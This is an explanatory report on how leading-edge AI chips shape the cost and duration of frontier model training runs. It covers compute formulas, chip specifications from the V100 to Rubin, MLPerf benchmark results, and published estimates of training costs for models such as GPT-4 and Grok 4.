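# How leading-edge AI chips affect the cost and timing of training frontier models

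## The claim and the arithmetic of a training run

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable in existence at its release. Training one takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (a one followed by 25 zeros), which developers run on thousands of specialised processors, called AI chips, working together for weeks or months. Nvidia, Google and a handful of other companies design these chips and release better ones every couple of years. Leading-edge chips are the newest one or two generations on sale. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) wrote in May that American AI companies cannot get enough AI chips, and the United States has restricted their export to China since October 2022. It therefore matters to both companies and governments whether a developer needs the newest chips to train a frontier model at an acceptable cost and soon enough to be useful.

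The best-known argument that developers need leading-edge chips comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter* (2020), Saif Khan and Alexander Mann argued that training a leading system was already slow and expensive on the best hardware. Older chips, whose transistors are larger and use more power, would make both problems at least ten times worse, they said, so nobody relying on them could stay at the frontier. They made the same argument about using finished models.

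Their "state-of-the-art" category is broad, though. Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing, or process node, in nanometres, and a smaller number means denser and more efficient transistors. In a short companion brief, *Why AI Chips Matter*, Khan (2020) counted every chip at 16 nanometres or below as state-of-the-art, which at the time included four generations and technology up to five years old. Arguing that a developer in 2020 could not make do with chips from before 2015 does not show that a developer in 2026 cannot make do with chips from 2022.

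The counterclaim is that better algorithms can make up for weaker hardware. Researchers keep finding ways to reach a given level of capability with fewer operations, which is known as improving algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency improves fast enough, a developer with older or fewer chips can train a model that would once have been out of reach. In stronger versions of the counterclaim, advanced chips stop being a bottleneck at all. A weaker version, that poor hardware delays a developer but doesn't shut it out, is more plausible, though it is harder to base a policy on.

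Both positions are about quantities that multiply together, and it is surprisingly easy to argue about one of them while thinking about another.

### What an AI chip does

A neural network is a very large collection of numbers, its parameters, arranged in grids called matrices. To process text, a computer turns it into numbers and multiplies them by one matrix after another. These multiplications are identical, predictable and mostly independent. A CPU, the general-purpose processor in a laptop, works largely in sequence and gains little from that regularity. An AI chip performs huge numbers of the multiplications at once. It also uses short, imprecise numbers, which work well enough for neural networks and take fewer transistors to handle. Nvidia's GPUs descend from graphics chips, while Google designed its TPU for neural networks from the start.

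A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers, and engineers rate a chip by how many FLOP it can do per second. The rating depends heavily on the precision of the numbers. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022 and is often used as a baseline for comparing other chips, is rated at 67 trillion FLOP per second with 64-bit numbers and about 989 trillion with the 16-bit numbers common in training.

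NVIDIA's specifications for the H100 list a different figure, 1,979 trillion operations per second for 16-bit arithmetic, with an asterisk. *H100*, a page on the chip from the university computing service Tübingen ML Cloud, explains that the asterisk means "with sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros in the matrices, and that the ordinary speed is half as high. Ordinary training does not benefit from the shortcut, so anyone who plans a run with the larger number will expect it to finish in half the time it needs.

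A chip's memory and its links to other chips matter as well as its speed. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with 405 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 810 gigabytes before training produces any working data, so the developer has to split a single copy across more than ten chips, and in practice many more. Those chips must exchange results constantly, and the links between them, called the interconnect, can slow down a cluster even when the individual chips are excellent.

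### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, or word fragment, in an enormous body of text. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters slightly after each wrong prediction. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Kaplan (2026), writing as Anthropic's chief science officer in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes RL as the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

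Inference means running the model to produce output, either for a paying user or for the attempts that RL needs. All three activities use AI chips but strain different parts of them.

### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of operations that go into training a model. For pretraining there is a rule of thumb that gets close to it without any knowledge of the hardware:

Training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

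The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token, as Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) set out in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. In the forward pass through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Training then needs a backward pass to work out how each parameter should change. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, from Epoch AI, explains why this takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. At each layer, the computer must calculate how the error depends on the layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's input, which is needed to calculate the changes in the layer before. Each calculation takes about as much work as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds about 4 operations, bringing the total to 6. Inference needs only the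 forward pass, so producing a token takes about 2 operations per active parameter.

The word "active" matters because many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the network. The rule leaves out parameters that a token doesn't use, because they require no arithmetic for that token.

By the rule, training a small model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text takes 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰, or 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A single H100 working at 40% of its peak speed would finish in three and a half days.

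The rule is reasonably accurate for large training runs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's 2024 paper on how it trained those models, reports a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest one. Meta's researchers calculated that the best use of that budget was a model with 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens. For those numbers, the rule gives 4.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 5% too high. The rule omits some computation, mainly that of relating each token to the others around it, which grows with the length of the text the model reads at one time. For most purposes, the error is small compared with the other uncertainties.

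Most leading developers keep their parameter and token counts secret, so outsiders estimate training compute from the hardware used, and the errors can be large. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for a widely used database of AI models, gives the example of ImageGPT, an image model from 2020 whose developer reported about 2,500 days of work by a single Nvidia V100 chip. That chip's peak is 125 trillion FLOP per second. Assuming it ran at 30% of peak, the total is 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the model's design where it can. Even the estimates it labels "confident" may be off by a factor of three in either direction, so comparisons between secret training runs are rough.

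### From operations to days and dollars

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves in practice. It never comes near 100%, because chips wait for data from memory and for each other across the interconnect, and some of the work does not divide evenly among them. Large runs typically reach 30–50%, according to Epoch AI.

With utilisation in hand, the length of a run follows from a division:

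Duration = training compute / (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

The cost follows from a multiplication:

Cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. A developer who rents chips pays the cloud company's price per chip-hour. A developer who owns them has to calculate the cost per chip-hour from the electricity, the building and a portion of the chips' purchase price, called the amortised cost. If the chips have a useful life of four years and a run occupies them for 73 days, the run uses up 5% of their life, so its cost should include 5% of their purchase price.

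A training run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 20,000 H100s would take about 73 days at 40% utilisation. Each chip has a peak of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so at that utilisation it sustains about 4 × 10¹⁴. At that speed, one chip would need 1.26 × 10¹¹ seconds to do the work, which is about 35 million chip-hours, or 4,000 years. Each dollar in the hourly price per chip therefore adds about $35 million to the cost, and at an illustrative $2 an hour the run costs about $70 million.

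These inputs are all realistic. A model with 400 billion active parameters and 21 trillion training tokens would need about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta used up to 16,384 H100s for its largest Llama 3 model, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that they ran at 38–43% utilisation.

The size is also still relevant in late 2026. The first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, but Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year used less, including some that advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that Anthropic's total includes RL. The largest Claude models may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Still, a run of half that size is a fair stand-in for a serious training effort, though probably not for the biggest ones.

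The same formulas apply to a slower chip. If an older chip sustains a third of the H100's speed, the example run takes 105 million chip-hours. That is 219 days on 20,000 of the older chips, and the developer would need 60,000 of them to finish in 73 days. The cost of the run depends on the hourly price, and it stays the same if an hour on the older chip costs a third as much.

The argument that older chips make training prohibitively expensive holds only if their price per hour falls by much less than their speed. There is some reason to expect this, because electricity puts a floor under the price. Even a free chip needs power to run, and an older chip uses more energy per operation than a new one. How high that floor is, compared with the purchase price of new chips, is an empirical question.

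### Better chips, more chips and other companies' chips

People who say that a developer "lacks the chips" may mean that its chips are slow, that it has too few, or that they do not come from Nvidia. These conditions often occur together, so they are easy to confuse, but they have different consequences.

Chip quality covers speed, memory, interconnect, efficiency and price-performance, which is the operations per second per dollar of hardware. The number of chips is a separate term in the duration formula, and more chips can largely make up for lower quality. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, argues in discussing export rules that the speed of a single chip has limited strategic relevance where developers can network different chips in similar ways, since they can build a cluster of whatever total speed they want. The growth of training compute over the past decade fits that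 view. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* cites an Epoch AI analysis that attributes about 40% of the growth to larger numbers of chips, 33% to longer runs and only 27% to better chips.

The substitution loses some efficiency. When Meta went from 8,192 to 16,384 H100s, the sustained speed of each chip fell from 430 to 400 trillion FLOP per second, so twice the chips did about 1.86 times the work. That loss was small, but Meta's engineers had carefully tuned the network, and a developer with slower links would likely see a larger one. More chips also require more buildings, more power, and a supplier willing to sell them.

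Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025. Nvidia accounted for about half of the units but over 66% of the computing capacity, which implies that its average chip was nearly twice as fast as the average chip from the other four. These averages mix old and new products, so they don't show how the companies' best chips compare. Google's newest TPUs, for example, are leading-edge chips in every sense that matters for training.

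TPUs also perform well in large clusters. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a paper on modelling AI infrastructure, cites a run on 6,144 of Google's older TPU v4 chips with a utilisation of 46.2%, above the range that Meta reported for its H100s. A frontier model trained on TPUs is therefore evidence that developers can do without Nvidia, but not that they can do without leading-edge chips.

"Maker" is ambiguous because most of these companies only design their chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all of the world's AI chips, including those designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, so a developer who switches from Nvidia to Google still depends on the same factories. The main exception is Huawei, whose Ascend chips made up roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025. They come from a separate manufacturing chain because American export controls restricted Huawei's access to TSMC. A Chinese laboratory may therefore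 have trained a frontier model on a modest number of good Nvidia chips or on a large number of weaker Huawei ones, and only the Huawei case would show that a developer can train such a model without TSMC's most advanced manufacturing.

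## Why newer chips do more work per dollar and per watt

The V100, NVIDIA's best training chip in 2017, has a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. The B200, released in 2024, is 18 times as fast, at 2,250 trillion, and uses a little over three times the power. Smaller transistors explain a good part of that gain, but far from all of it.

The table compares these chips with newer ones: NVIDIA's Rubin, which reached customers in 2026; Google's seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood; and two of Huawei's Ascend chips. The figures come from the makers' published specifications. Speeds are peak rates without the sparsity shortcut, in trillions of operations per second.

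| Chip | Process node | Peak 16-bit speed | Peak 8-bit speed | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Power (watts) | Peak 16-bit speed per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 12 nm | 125 | – | 0.9 | 300 | 0.42 |
| A100 (2020) | 7 nm | 312 | 624* | 2.0 | 400 | 0.78 |
| H100 (2022) | 5 nm family | 989 | 1,979 | 3.35 | 700 | 1.41 |
| B200 (2024) | 5 nm family | 2,250 | 4,500 | 8.0 | 1,000 | 2.25 |
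| Rubin (2026) | 3 nm | 4,000 | 17,500 | 19.2 | – | – |
| Ironwood TPU (2025) | 3 or 5 nm | 2,307 | 4,614 | 7.4 | – | – |
| Ascend 910C (2025) | 7 nm | 752 | 1,504* | 3.2 | – | – |
| Ascend 950DT (2026) | – | – | 1,000 | 4.0 | – | – |

*Whole numbers only, which are of little use in training.

The table has no 8-bit figure for the V100 because the chip's matrix circuits cannot handle 8-bit numbers. For Rubin, NVIDIA lists no power figure per chip, only that 40,000 fit in a 100-megawatt data centre. That comes to 2,500 watts each, but it includes cooling, networking and everything else in the building, so it is not comparable with the other rows.

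### Smaller transistors

A transistor is a switch, and a smaller one takes up less area and needs less charge to flip.

Area matters because the machines that print the circuits cannot expose much more than 800 square millimetres at once, which limits the size of a single piece of silicon, called a die. The V100 and H100 dies are both about 815 square millimetres, but the V100 has 21 billion transistors and the H100 has 80 billion.

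The energy a transistor uses per switch has fallen more slowly than its area. The H100 has nearly four times as many transistors as the V100, so with all of them running it draws more power, 700 watts compared with 300.

### Circuits for matrix multiplication

When a general-purpose circuit multiplies two numbers, much of the work is overhead, because the circuit also has to read an instruction, fetch the numbers and store the result. The V100 introduced what NVIDIA calls tensor cores, which multiply two four-by-four matrices in one step. One instruction then covers 64 multiplications, and the circuit uses each number it fetches four times.

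In 16-bit arithmetic, the V100's peak speed was about six times that of its predecessor, the P100, which peaked at about 21 trillion operations per second. Both chips draw 300 watts, and the V100's 12 nm process was only a refinement of the P100's 16 nm one, so nearly all of the increase came from design. Google's TPUs apply the same idea on a larger scale, with a grid of thousands of multipliers that pass numbers directly to their neighbours.

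A chip can only get this gain once, though. Later tensor cores handle larger matrices and are more efficient, but no improvement since has matched the gain from the first ones.

### Shorter numbers

Short numbers need fewer transistors and less memory, and the same wires can carry more of them per second. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that halving the precision doubles a chip's speed. Developers have gone from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit and then 8-bit, and some now use 4-bit numbers for part of the work.

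It is hard to train accurately with 4-bit numbers because each can take only 16 values, too few for most of the calculations in training. NVIDIA's 4-bit format, NVFP4, gives each small block of numbers a shared scaling factor, which adjusts the 16 values to fit the numbers in that block. In November 2025 NVIDIA submitted the first 4-bit training runs to an industry benchmark, but its engineers switched to 8-bit numbers for the last few steps to recover accuracy.

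Chip designers now put most of their effort into the short formats. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, compares Rubin with the GB200, a higher-power version of the B200 that runs in racks of 72. Rubin's peak speed is about 3.5 times as high in 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic, but only about 1.6 times as high in 16-bit. A developer who still trains in 16 bits would see less than half of the advertised improvement.

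There is little left to gain from shorter number formats. Epoch AI judges that developers had captured most of the easy gains by 2025, and it is hard to see what a useful 2-bit training format would look like.

### Memory and interconnect

A fast processor has to wait if its data arrives late. AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor in the same package and connected to it by thousands of short wires. Memory bandwidth has risen about 21-fold from the V100 to Rubin.

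Memory bandwidth has still not kept up with arithmetic speed. In the time the V100 takes to load one byte, it can do about 140 operations at 16 bits. The H100 can do about 295, and Rubin can do more than 900 at 8 bits. Large matrix multiplications can still run fast because they use each number many times. Other steps in training, such as rescaling the values that pass between layers, do only a few operations on each number, so their speed depends on memory bandwidth.

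Memory capacity also matters. NVIDIA's GB300, an upgraded GB200, has 1.5 times as much memory. According to NVIDIA, this lets developers split a model across smaller groups of chips, which then spend less time waiting for each other.

The interconnect between chips has become faster too. On the H100, NVIDIA's NVLink carries seven times as much data as the standard PCI Express connection, according to an older Epoch AI study. NVLink bandwidth per chip has risen from 0.3 terabytes per second on the V100 to 3 on Rubin. NVLink also now connects 72 chips in a rack, up from eight in a server. Comparisons based on a chip's peak speed don't capture these improvements.

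### How much comes from the factory

The V100 and the H100 are almost exactly the same size, so comparing them gives a rough split between the gains from manufacturing and those from design. The H100 has 3.8 times as many transistors and 7.9 times the 16-bit speed. If we attribute a 3.8-fold speedup to the new manufacturing process, a factor of about 2.1 remains for better design, faster clocks and higher power. Using 8-bit numbers doubles the speed again, for a total factor of about 16, or four doublings. Manufacturing supplied about two of those doublings, design and power one, and the shorter number format one.

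Some of the "design" doubling would not have happened without the denser process, which gave the designers the transistors for larger tensor cores and kept the chip from using even more power.

The step from the H100 to the B200 is a better test, because the manufacturing process hardly changed. NVIDIA makes the B200 on a process that TSMC markets as 4 nm. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components places that process in the 5 nm family, along with the H100's. The B200 is 2.3 times as fast as the H100. Most of the gain comes from putting two large dies in one package, and each die is only about 14% faster than an H100. But the B200 draws 1,000 watts, while two H100s would draw 1,400, so the B200 does about 60% more work per watt than the H100.

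A company without access to the best factories can use the same methods. Huawei's 910C, made at 7 nm, also joins two dies in one package and reaches about three-quarters of the H100's peak 16-bit throughput. But a designer cannot easily recover the energy efficiency lost by using an old process, because every extra die adds its full share of power.

Manufacturing also accounts for only part of the improvement across the industry. Epoch AI found in its hardware database that raw operations per second grew by about 20% a year, and that tensor cores and shorter number formats added to that growth. Rahman reports in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that 16-bit performance grew by 36% a year.

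### What a dollar buys

According to Epoch AI, AI chip performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year after inflation between 2023 and the end of 2025. At that rate, it doubles every 1.7 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard still listed this as the current figure in November 2026.

Epoch AI calculates performance per dollar by adding up the peak performance of the chips sold each quarter and dividing by what buyers paid. The series covers 24 chip models, and the best-selling ones count the most. The 90% confidence interval for annual growth in performance per dollar is 36% to 66%.

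Performance here means operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An 8-bit operation therefore counts half as much as a 16-bit one, so a chip that does 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones has the same measured performance on both. This is a sensible way to compare hardware, but it leaves out much of what developers gained by switching to numbers with fewer bits.

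The growth was also very uneven. Price-performance rose by 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, GB200 and GB300. This trend is a weak basis for a forecast because it depends so heavily on one change of generation. Epoch AI's longer series, which compares successive chips since the early 2010s, is probably safer to plan with. It shows price-performance doubling about every 2.5 years, or growing 32% a year.

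The estimates for single chips are more revealing than the average. They take the H100 at its 2025 price as 1:

| Chip and quarter | Performance per dollar |
|---|---|
| A100, end of 2023 | 0.65 |
| H100, end of 2023 | 0.82 |
| GB200, end of 2025 | 1.76 |
| GB300, end of 2025 | 2.33 |
| TPU v6e, end of 2025 | 5.88 |

At the end of 2023, an H100 gave a buyer only about 26% more performance per dollar than an A100, though it was more than three times as fast. NVIDIA had raised the price enough to capture most of the benefit itself. The GB300 gives about 3.6 times as much performance per dollar as the A100 did. These figures count only the purchase price of the chips, not electricity or buildings.

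The figure for the TPU v6e, the generation before Ironwood, looks very good, but it is based on Google's cost rather than a market price. Google has its chips made for its own data centres, so Epoch AI counts what Google pays its manufacturing partners. For NVIDIA's chips, it counts the market price, which includes NVIDIA's large profit margin. An outside customer who rents a TPU pays Google's margin too. The comparison therefore reflects who keeps the profit more than whose engineering is better.

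### What a watt buys

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) measures efficiency as peak speed per watt. The H100 performs 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per second per watt. At 40% growth a year, efficiency doubles about every two years. Epoch AI's overview of AI chips, updated in November 2026, repeats the 40% but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which is inconsistent because it implies growth of only about 29% a year.

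NVIDIA's chips fit the slower rate better. From the V100 to the B200, 16-bit speed per watt rose 5.4-fold in seven years, or 27% a year. The rate reaches 40% only if the V100's 16-bit speed is compared with the B200's 8-bit speed.

Performance per dollar and performance per watt have improved at about the same pace, so a dollar's worth of new chips draws roughly as much power as a dollar's worth of old ones did. A developer that doubles its spending on chips therefore needs about twice as much power, even though the new ones are more efficient.

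### Measured training speeds

MLPerf Training, a benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, provides the best public evidence of how chips perform in practice rather than at their peak. Companies train the same model to the same quality and report how long it took. They train it only part of the way, so the times are in minutes. MLCommons (2026) says the tests cover the full system of models, software and hardware.

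The table compares the measured speedups with the ratios of peak speed. Each row compares equal numbers of chips. "Hopper" is the chip generation that includes the H100. The last column compares the chips in their fastest training formats, 8-bit for Hopper and 4-bit for the others.

| Newer and older chip | Model and number of chips | Measured speedup | Peak ratio, 8-bit | Peak ratio, fastest format |
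|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200, Hopper | Llama 3.1 405B, 512 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| GB300, Hopper | Llama 3.1 405B, 512 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 7.6 |
| GB300, GB200 | DeepSeek-V3, 2,048 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Rubin, GB300 | DeepSeek-V3, 1,024 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Rubin, GB200 | DeepSeek-V3, 256 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Rubin, GB200 | Llama 3.1 8B, 72 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

In the newest results, from November 2026, NVIDIA (2026) reports that 1,024 Rubin chips trained DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, in 4.14 minutes, while the same number of GB300s took 8.03 minutes. Rubin's speed advantage ranged from 1.4 to 2 times across the benchmark's seven models and was largest on DeepSeek-V3. The comparisons with the GB200 come from CoreWeave, a cloud company that ran both chips itself.

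These results are good, but they fall short of NVIDIA's advertising. The largest speedup over the GB200 in CoreWeave's tests was 2.7x, whereas NVIDIA claims on its product page that Rubin can train mixture-of-experts models with a quarter as many chips as the GB200. That claim is a projection for a model with 10 trillion parameters, much larger than any in the benchmark, and it may hold at that size.

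Much of the shortfall arises because only the matrix multiplications speed up in line with the peak. Rubin's memory bandwidth is about 2.4 times the GB200's, so the steps that wait for memory speed up by about that much at best. A run that mixes the two should speed up by between 2.4 and 3.5 times, as DeepSeek-V3 does. Llama 3.1 8B speeds up by only 1.9 times, which suggests that a good part of its time is spent on work that neither faster arithmetic nor faster memory helps, such as communication between chips. The model is small, so spreading it over 72 chips leaves each chip with little to compute between exchanges.

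The GB300 beat Hopper by 4.2 times, although its 8-bit peak is only 2.5 times as high. This is because the GB300 runs used 4-bit numbers, which Hopper's tensor cores cannot handle. The ratio between the two chips' peaks in their fastest formats is 7.6, so the measured gain is again well below the peak ratio.

Comparisons between chips can also include gains from software. NVIDIA found the GB300 1.9 times as fast as the GB200 on Llama 3.1 405B, but it took the GB200's time from the previous round of the benchmark. Between those rounds, 4-bit training and better software raised the performance of each Blackwell chip by 42% in another of NVIDIA's comparisons. If the same gain applied here, the new hardware alone made training only about 1.3 times as fast. That is close to the 1.4 in Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.0*, where both chips ran DeepSeek-V3 in the same round.

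Results from a single round are therefore more trustworthy, though they still favour whoever tuned their system best. In the November round, 8,192 GB300s completed the DeepSeek-V3 benchmark in 1.53 minutes and the same number of Ironwood TPUs took 1.70, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*. Google's complete system thus came within about 10% of NVIDIA's at that scale. The German hardware site warns against treating such results as comparisons of individual chips, because servers, networks and software all affect them.

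Old chips benefit from better software too. In three months of 2026, NVIDIA's engineers raised the GB300's sustained speed on DeepSeek-V3 from 1,298 to 1,648 trillion operations per second without changing the hardware, though that was still only about a third of its 8-bit peak. Software also sped up the H100. Wccftech reports that by late 2024 it trained GPT-3 70% faster than it had in June 2023, and about six times as fast as the A100. The H100's 16-bit peak is only 3.2 times the A100's, so most of the remaining gap probably came from 8-bit arithmetic, which the A100 does not offer for training, and from software written after the H100 went on sale.

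## What frontier training runs cost and how much of the bill is chips

Developers of frontier models seldom publish what a training run cost, so most dollar figures are outsiders' estimates. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) describes the methods behind many of them. The researchers examined 41 models, each among the ten with the most training compute at its release. They estimated the cost of the final training run in two ways, from the cost of the hardware and from cloud rental prices. For four models, they also estimated the cost of experiments and staff.

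### From the price of a cluster to the cost of a run

Cottier and colleagues estimate that the cluster used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost $800 million. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. An NVIDIA A100 cost about $15,000 in 2020. A complete server cost about 1.66 times as much as its eight chips, and networking the servers into a cluster added another 23%, so each chip's share of the cluster came to about $31,000. OpenAI used around 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days, according to leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* At $31,000 per chip, the cluster cost about $770 million.

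Cottier and colleagues amortised this price by charging the run for the value the cluster lost during training. They assumed that hardware loses about 28% of its value each year, because newer chips offer more performance for the money. When training began, around May 2022, A100s had been available for about 21 months, so an $800 million cluster was worth about $460 million. Over the next three months or so, it lost another 8% of that value, or $37 million. Electricity brings the total to about $40 million.

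The run therefore cost about a twentieth as much as the hardware. But it needed the whole cluster, so a developer must either spend the full $800 million or rent from a cloud company that already has.

This method requires the type of chip, its price, the dates of the run and the number of chip-hours. Chip-hours are often the least certain input. If the developer hasn't published them, the estimator has to divide the training compute by a guess at the chips' sustained speed, and the result may be off by a factor of three. TPUs are even harder to price because Google did not sell them, so they had no market price. Cottier and colleagues took a middle value between the cost of manufacturing a TPU v4, about $2,200, and the price of an equally fast NVIDIA chip, about $12,100, and considered the result accurate only to within a factor of four.

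Changing the depreciation rate to 21% or 34% a year moved the estimates by 15% at most. The effect is small because chips that lose value faster are worth less when training starts, but the run uses up a larger share of that value.

Together, these errors give a 90% range of 0.3 to 4 times the estimate for models trained on GPUs, and 0.2 to 5 times for models trained on TPUs. GPT-4 may have cost between $12 million and $160 million. The estimate for Google's Gemini Ultra is $30 million, with a range of $6 million to $150 million, so it is unclear which model cost more. The method also leaves out the cost of the data centre building, the staff who run it and the interest on any loans.

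### Rental prices as a check

The rental method is much simpler because a cloud company's hourly price covers electricity, networking and the building. But the price also includes the company's profit, and large customers rarely pay the published rate. Cottier and colleagues used the discounted rate for a three-year commitment and still got costs about twice as high, on average, as with the hardware method. An error in the chip-hours affects both methods equally, so agreement between them doesn't show that the chip-hours are right.

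Only two models had enough public data for a comparison with real costs. Meta reported paying $2,500 an hour for 793.5 hours to train OPT-175B, a language model from 2022, or just under $2 million in total. The rental method gave $1.5 million and the hardware method $700,000. For BLOOM, a model of similar size from an international research project, the final run cost about $1.2 million. The rental method gave about $2 million and the hardware method less than $1 million. Because the hardware method was too low both times, the $40 million could well be an underestimate, although these projects were small compared with GPT-4 and a large company that owns its cluster probably pays less.

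The two methods have since given the same estimate in at least one case. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used 246 million H100-hours to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. At a rental price of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour, the run cost about $490 million, and the hardware method also gave $490 million. The match suggests competition had pushed rental prices close to the cost of owning the chips.

### The share that goes to chips

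Chips are the largest item in the cost of a final run, but they are less than half of it. Cottier and colleagues give these average shares:

| Part of the final run's cost | Share |
|---|---|
| AI chips | 44% |
| Rest of the server, including the seller's markup | 29% |
| Interconnect between servers | 17% |
| Electricity | 9% |

The split between the three kinds of hardware is less precise than it looks. Cottier and colleagues assumed that the interconnect is always 19% of a cluster's price, based on one NVIDIA reference design. They derived the server's share from just three comparisons of NVIDIA's server and single-chip prices.

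Electricity's share of the cost varies by model but has stayed small. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 310 gigawatt-hours, priced at 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. That comes to about $39 million, or 8% of the total, and to 16 cents of the roughly $2 rental price for each H100-hour. Electricity sets a minimum cost for running an older chip, but that minimum is low for a chip as efficient as the H100.

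The chips' share shrinks further if the bill includes everything the developer did to produce the model. Cottier and colleagues multiplied the final run's compute for GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra by a factor of 1.2 to 4 (median 2.2) to cover failed attempts, smaller test models and fine-tuning. This raised GPT-4's hardware cost to $90 million.

They then added the cost of research staff. They counted the contributors listed for each model, guessed how much time each had spent on it (typically a fifth of their time), and multiplied by a median of $330,000 a year in pay, shares and overheads. Staff made up 29–49% of the total cost, computing hardware 47–64% and electricity 2–6%. If chips make up about half of the hardware cost, as they do in the final run, they account for 23–31% of the cost of developing a model.

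The staff share of the cost depends heavily on a guess about how much time contributors spent on the model. It was highest for Gemini Ultra, whose paper lists 941 contributors, compared with 284 for GPT-4. Cottier and colleagues suspected that they had overestimated the Gemini contributors' work. Google's cheap TPUs also raised the staff share by lowering the hardware cost.

The 44% figure is too narrow for judging how much chip quality matters. A developer with slower chips needs more of them, and each needs its own share of a server, network links and power supply. Nearly the whole cost of the final run, but little of the salary cost, therefore depends on how much work each chip does.

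### What runs cost now

Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of frontier runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Epoch AI has since extended their list of estimates. In this selection from that list, costs are in 2023 dollars, and the last column divides cost by training compute.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost of final run | Cost per 10²⁵ FLOP |
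|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | $2 million | $65 million |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $40 million | $19 million |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | $30 million | $6 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | $50 million | $13 million |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | $500 million | $10 million |

Training compute rose about 1,600-fold between GPT-3 and Grok 4, but its cost rose only about 250-fold because each operation became six or seven times cheaper. Gemini Ultra looks cheap partly because the estimate uses a low price for Google's TPUs.

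Epoch AI now gives two growth rates for training costs. The page with the list still has 2.4 times a year, while the dashboard had 3.5 in November 2026. The rates probably differ because they cover different models. The longer series goes back to 2016 and includes image and game-playing systems, whereas the dashboard's estimate that training compute grows 5-fold a year is for frontier language models since 2020. If compute grows 5-fold and each operation becomes about 1.4 times cheaper, cost grows about 3.5-fold. In the table, cost grows a little under threefold a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4, which is between Epoch AI's two rates.

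The list doesn't include OpenAI's GPT-4.5, from February 2025, but Epoch AI estimated its rental cost separately, assuming 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of each range gives about $400 million. Using all the low values gives $130 million and all the high values $1.2 billion, but the inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme.

The figures for Grok 4 imply surprisingly efficient use of the chips. If 246 million H100-hours produced 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, each chip sustained about 565 trillion operations per second, or 57% of its 16-bit peak. Meta reached 38–43% on a simpler run. xAI may have used 8-bit numbers for part of the work, which would explain the gap. Otherwise, either the compute estimate is too high or the chip-hour estimate is too low. Both estimates rely largely on public statements by xAI that Epoch AI itself describes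 as often vague.

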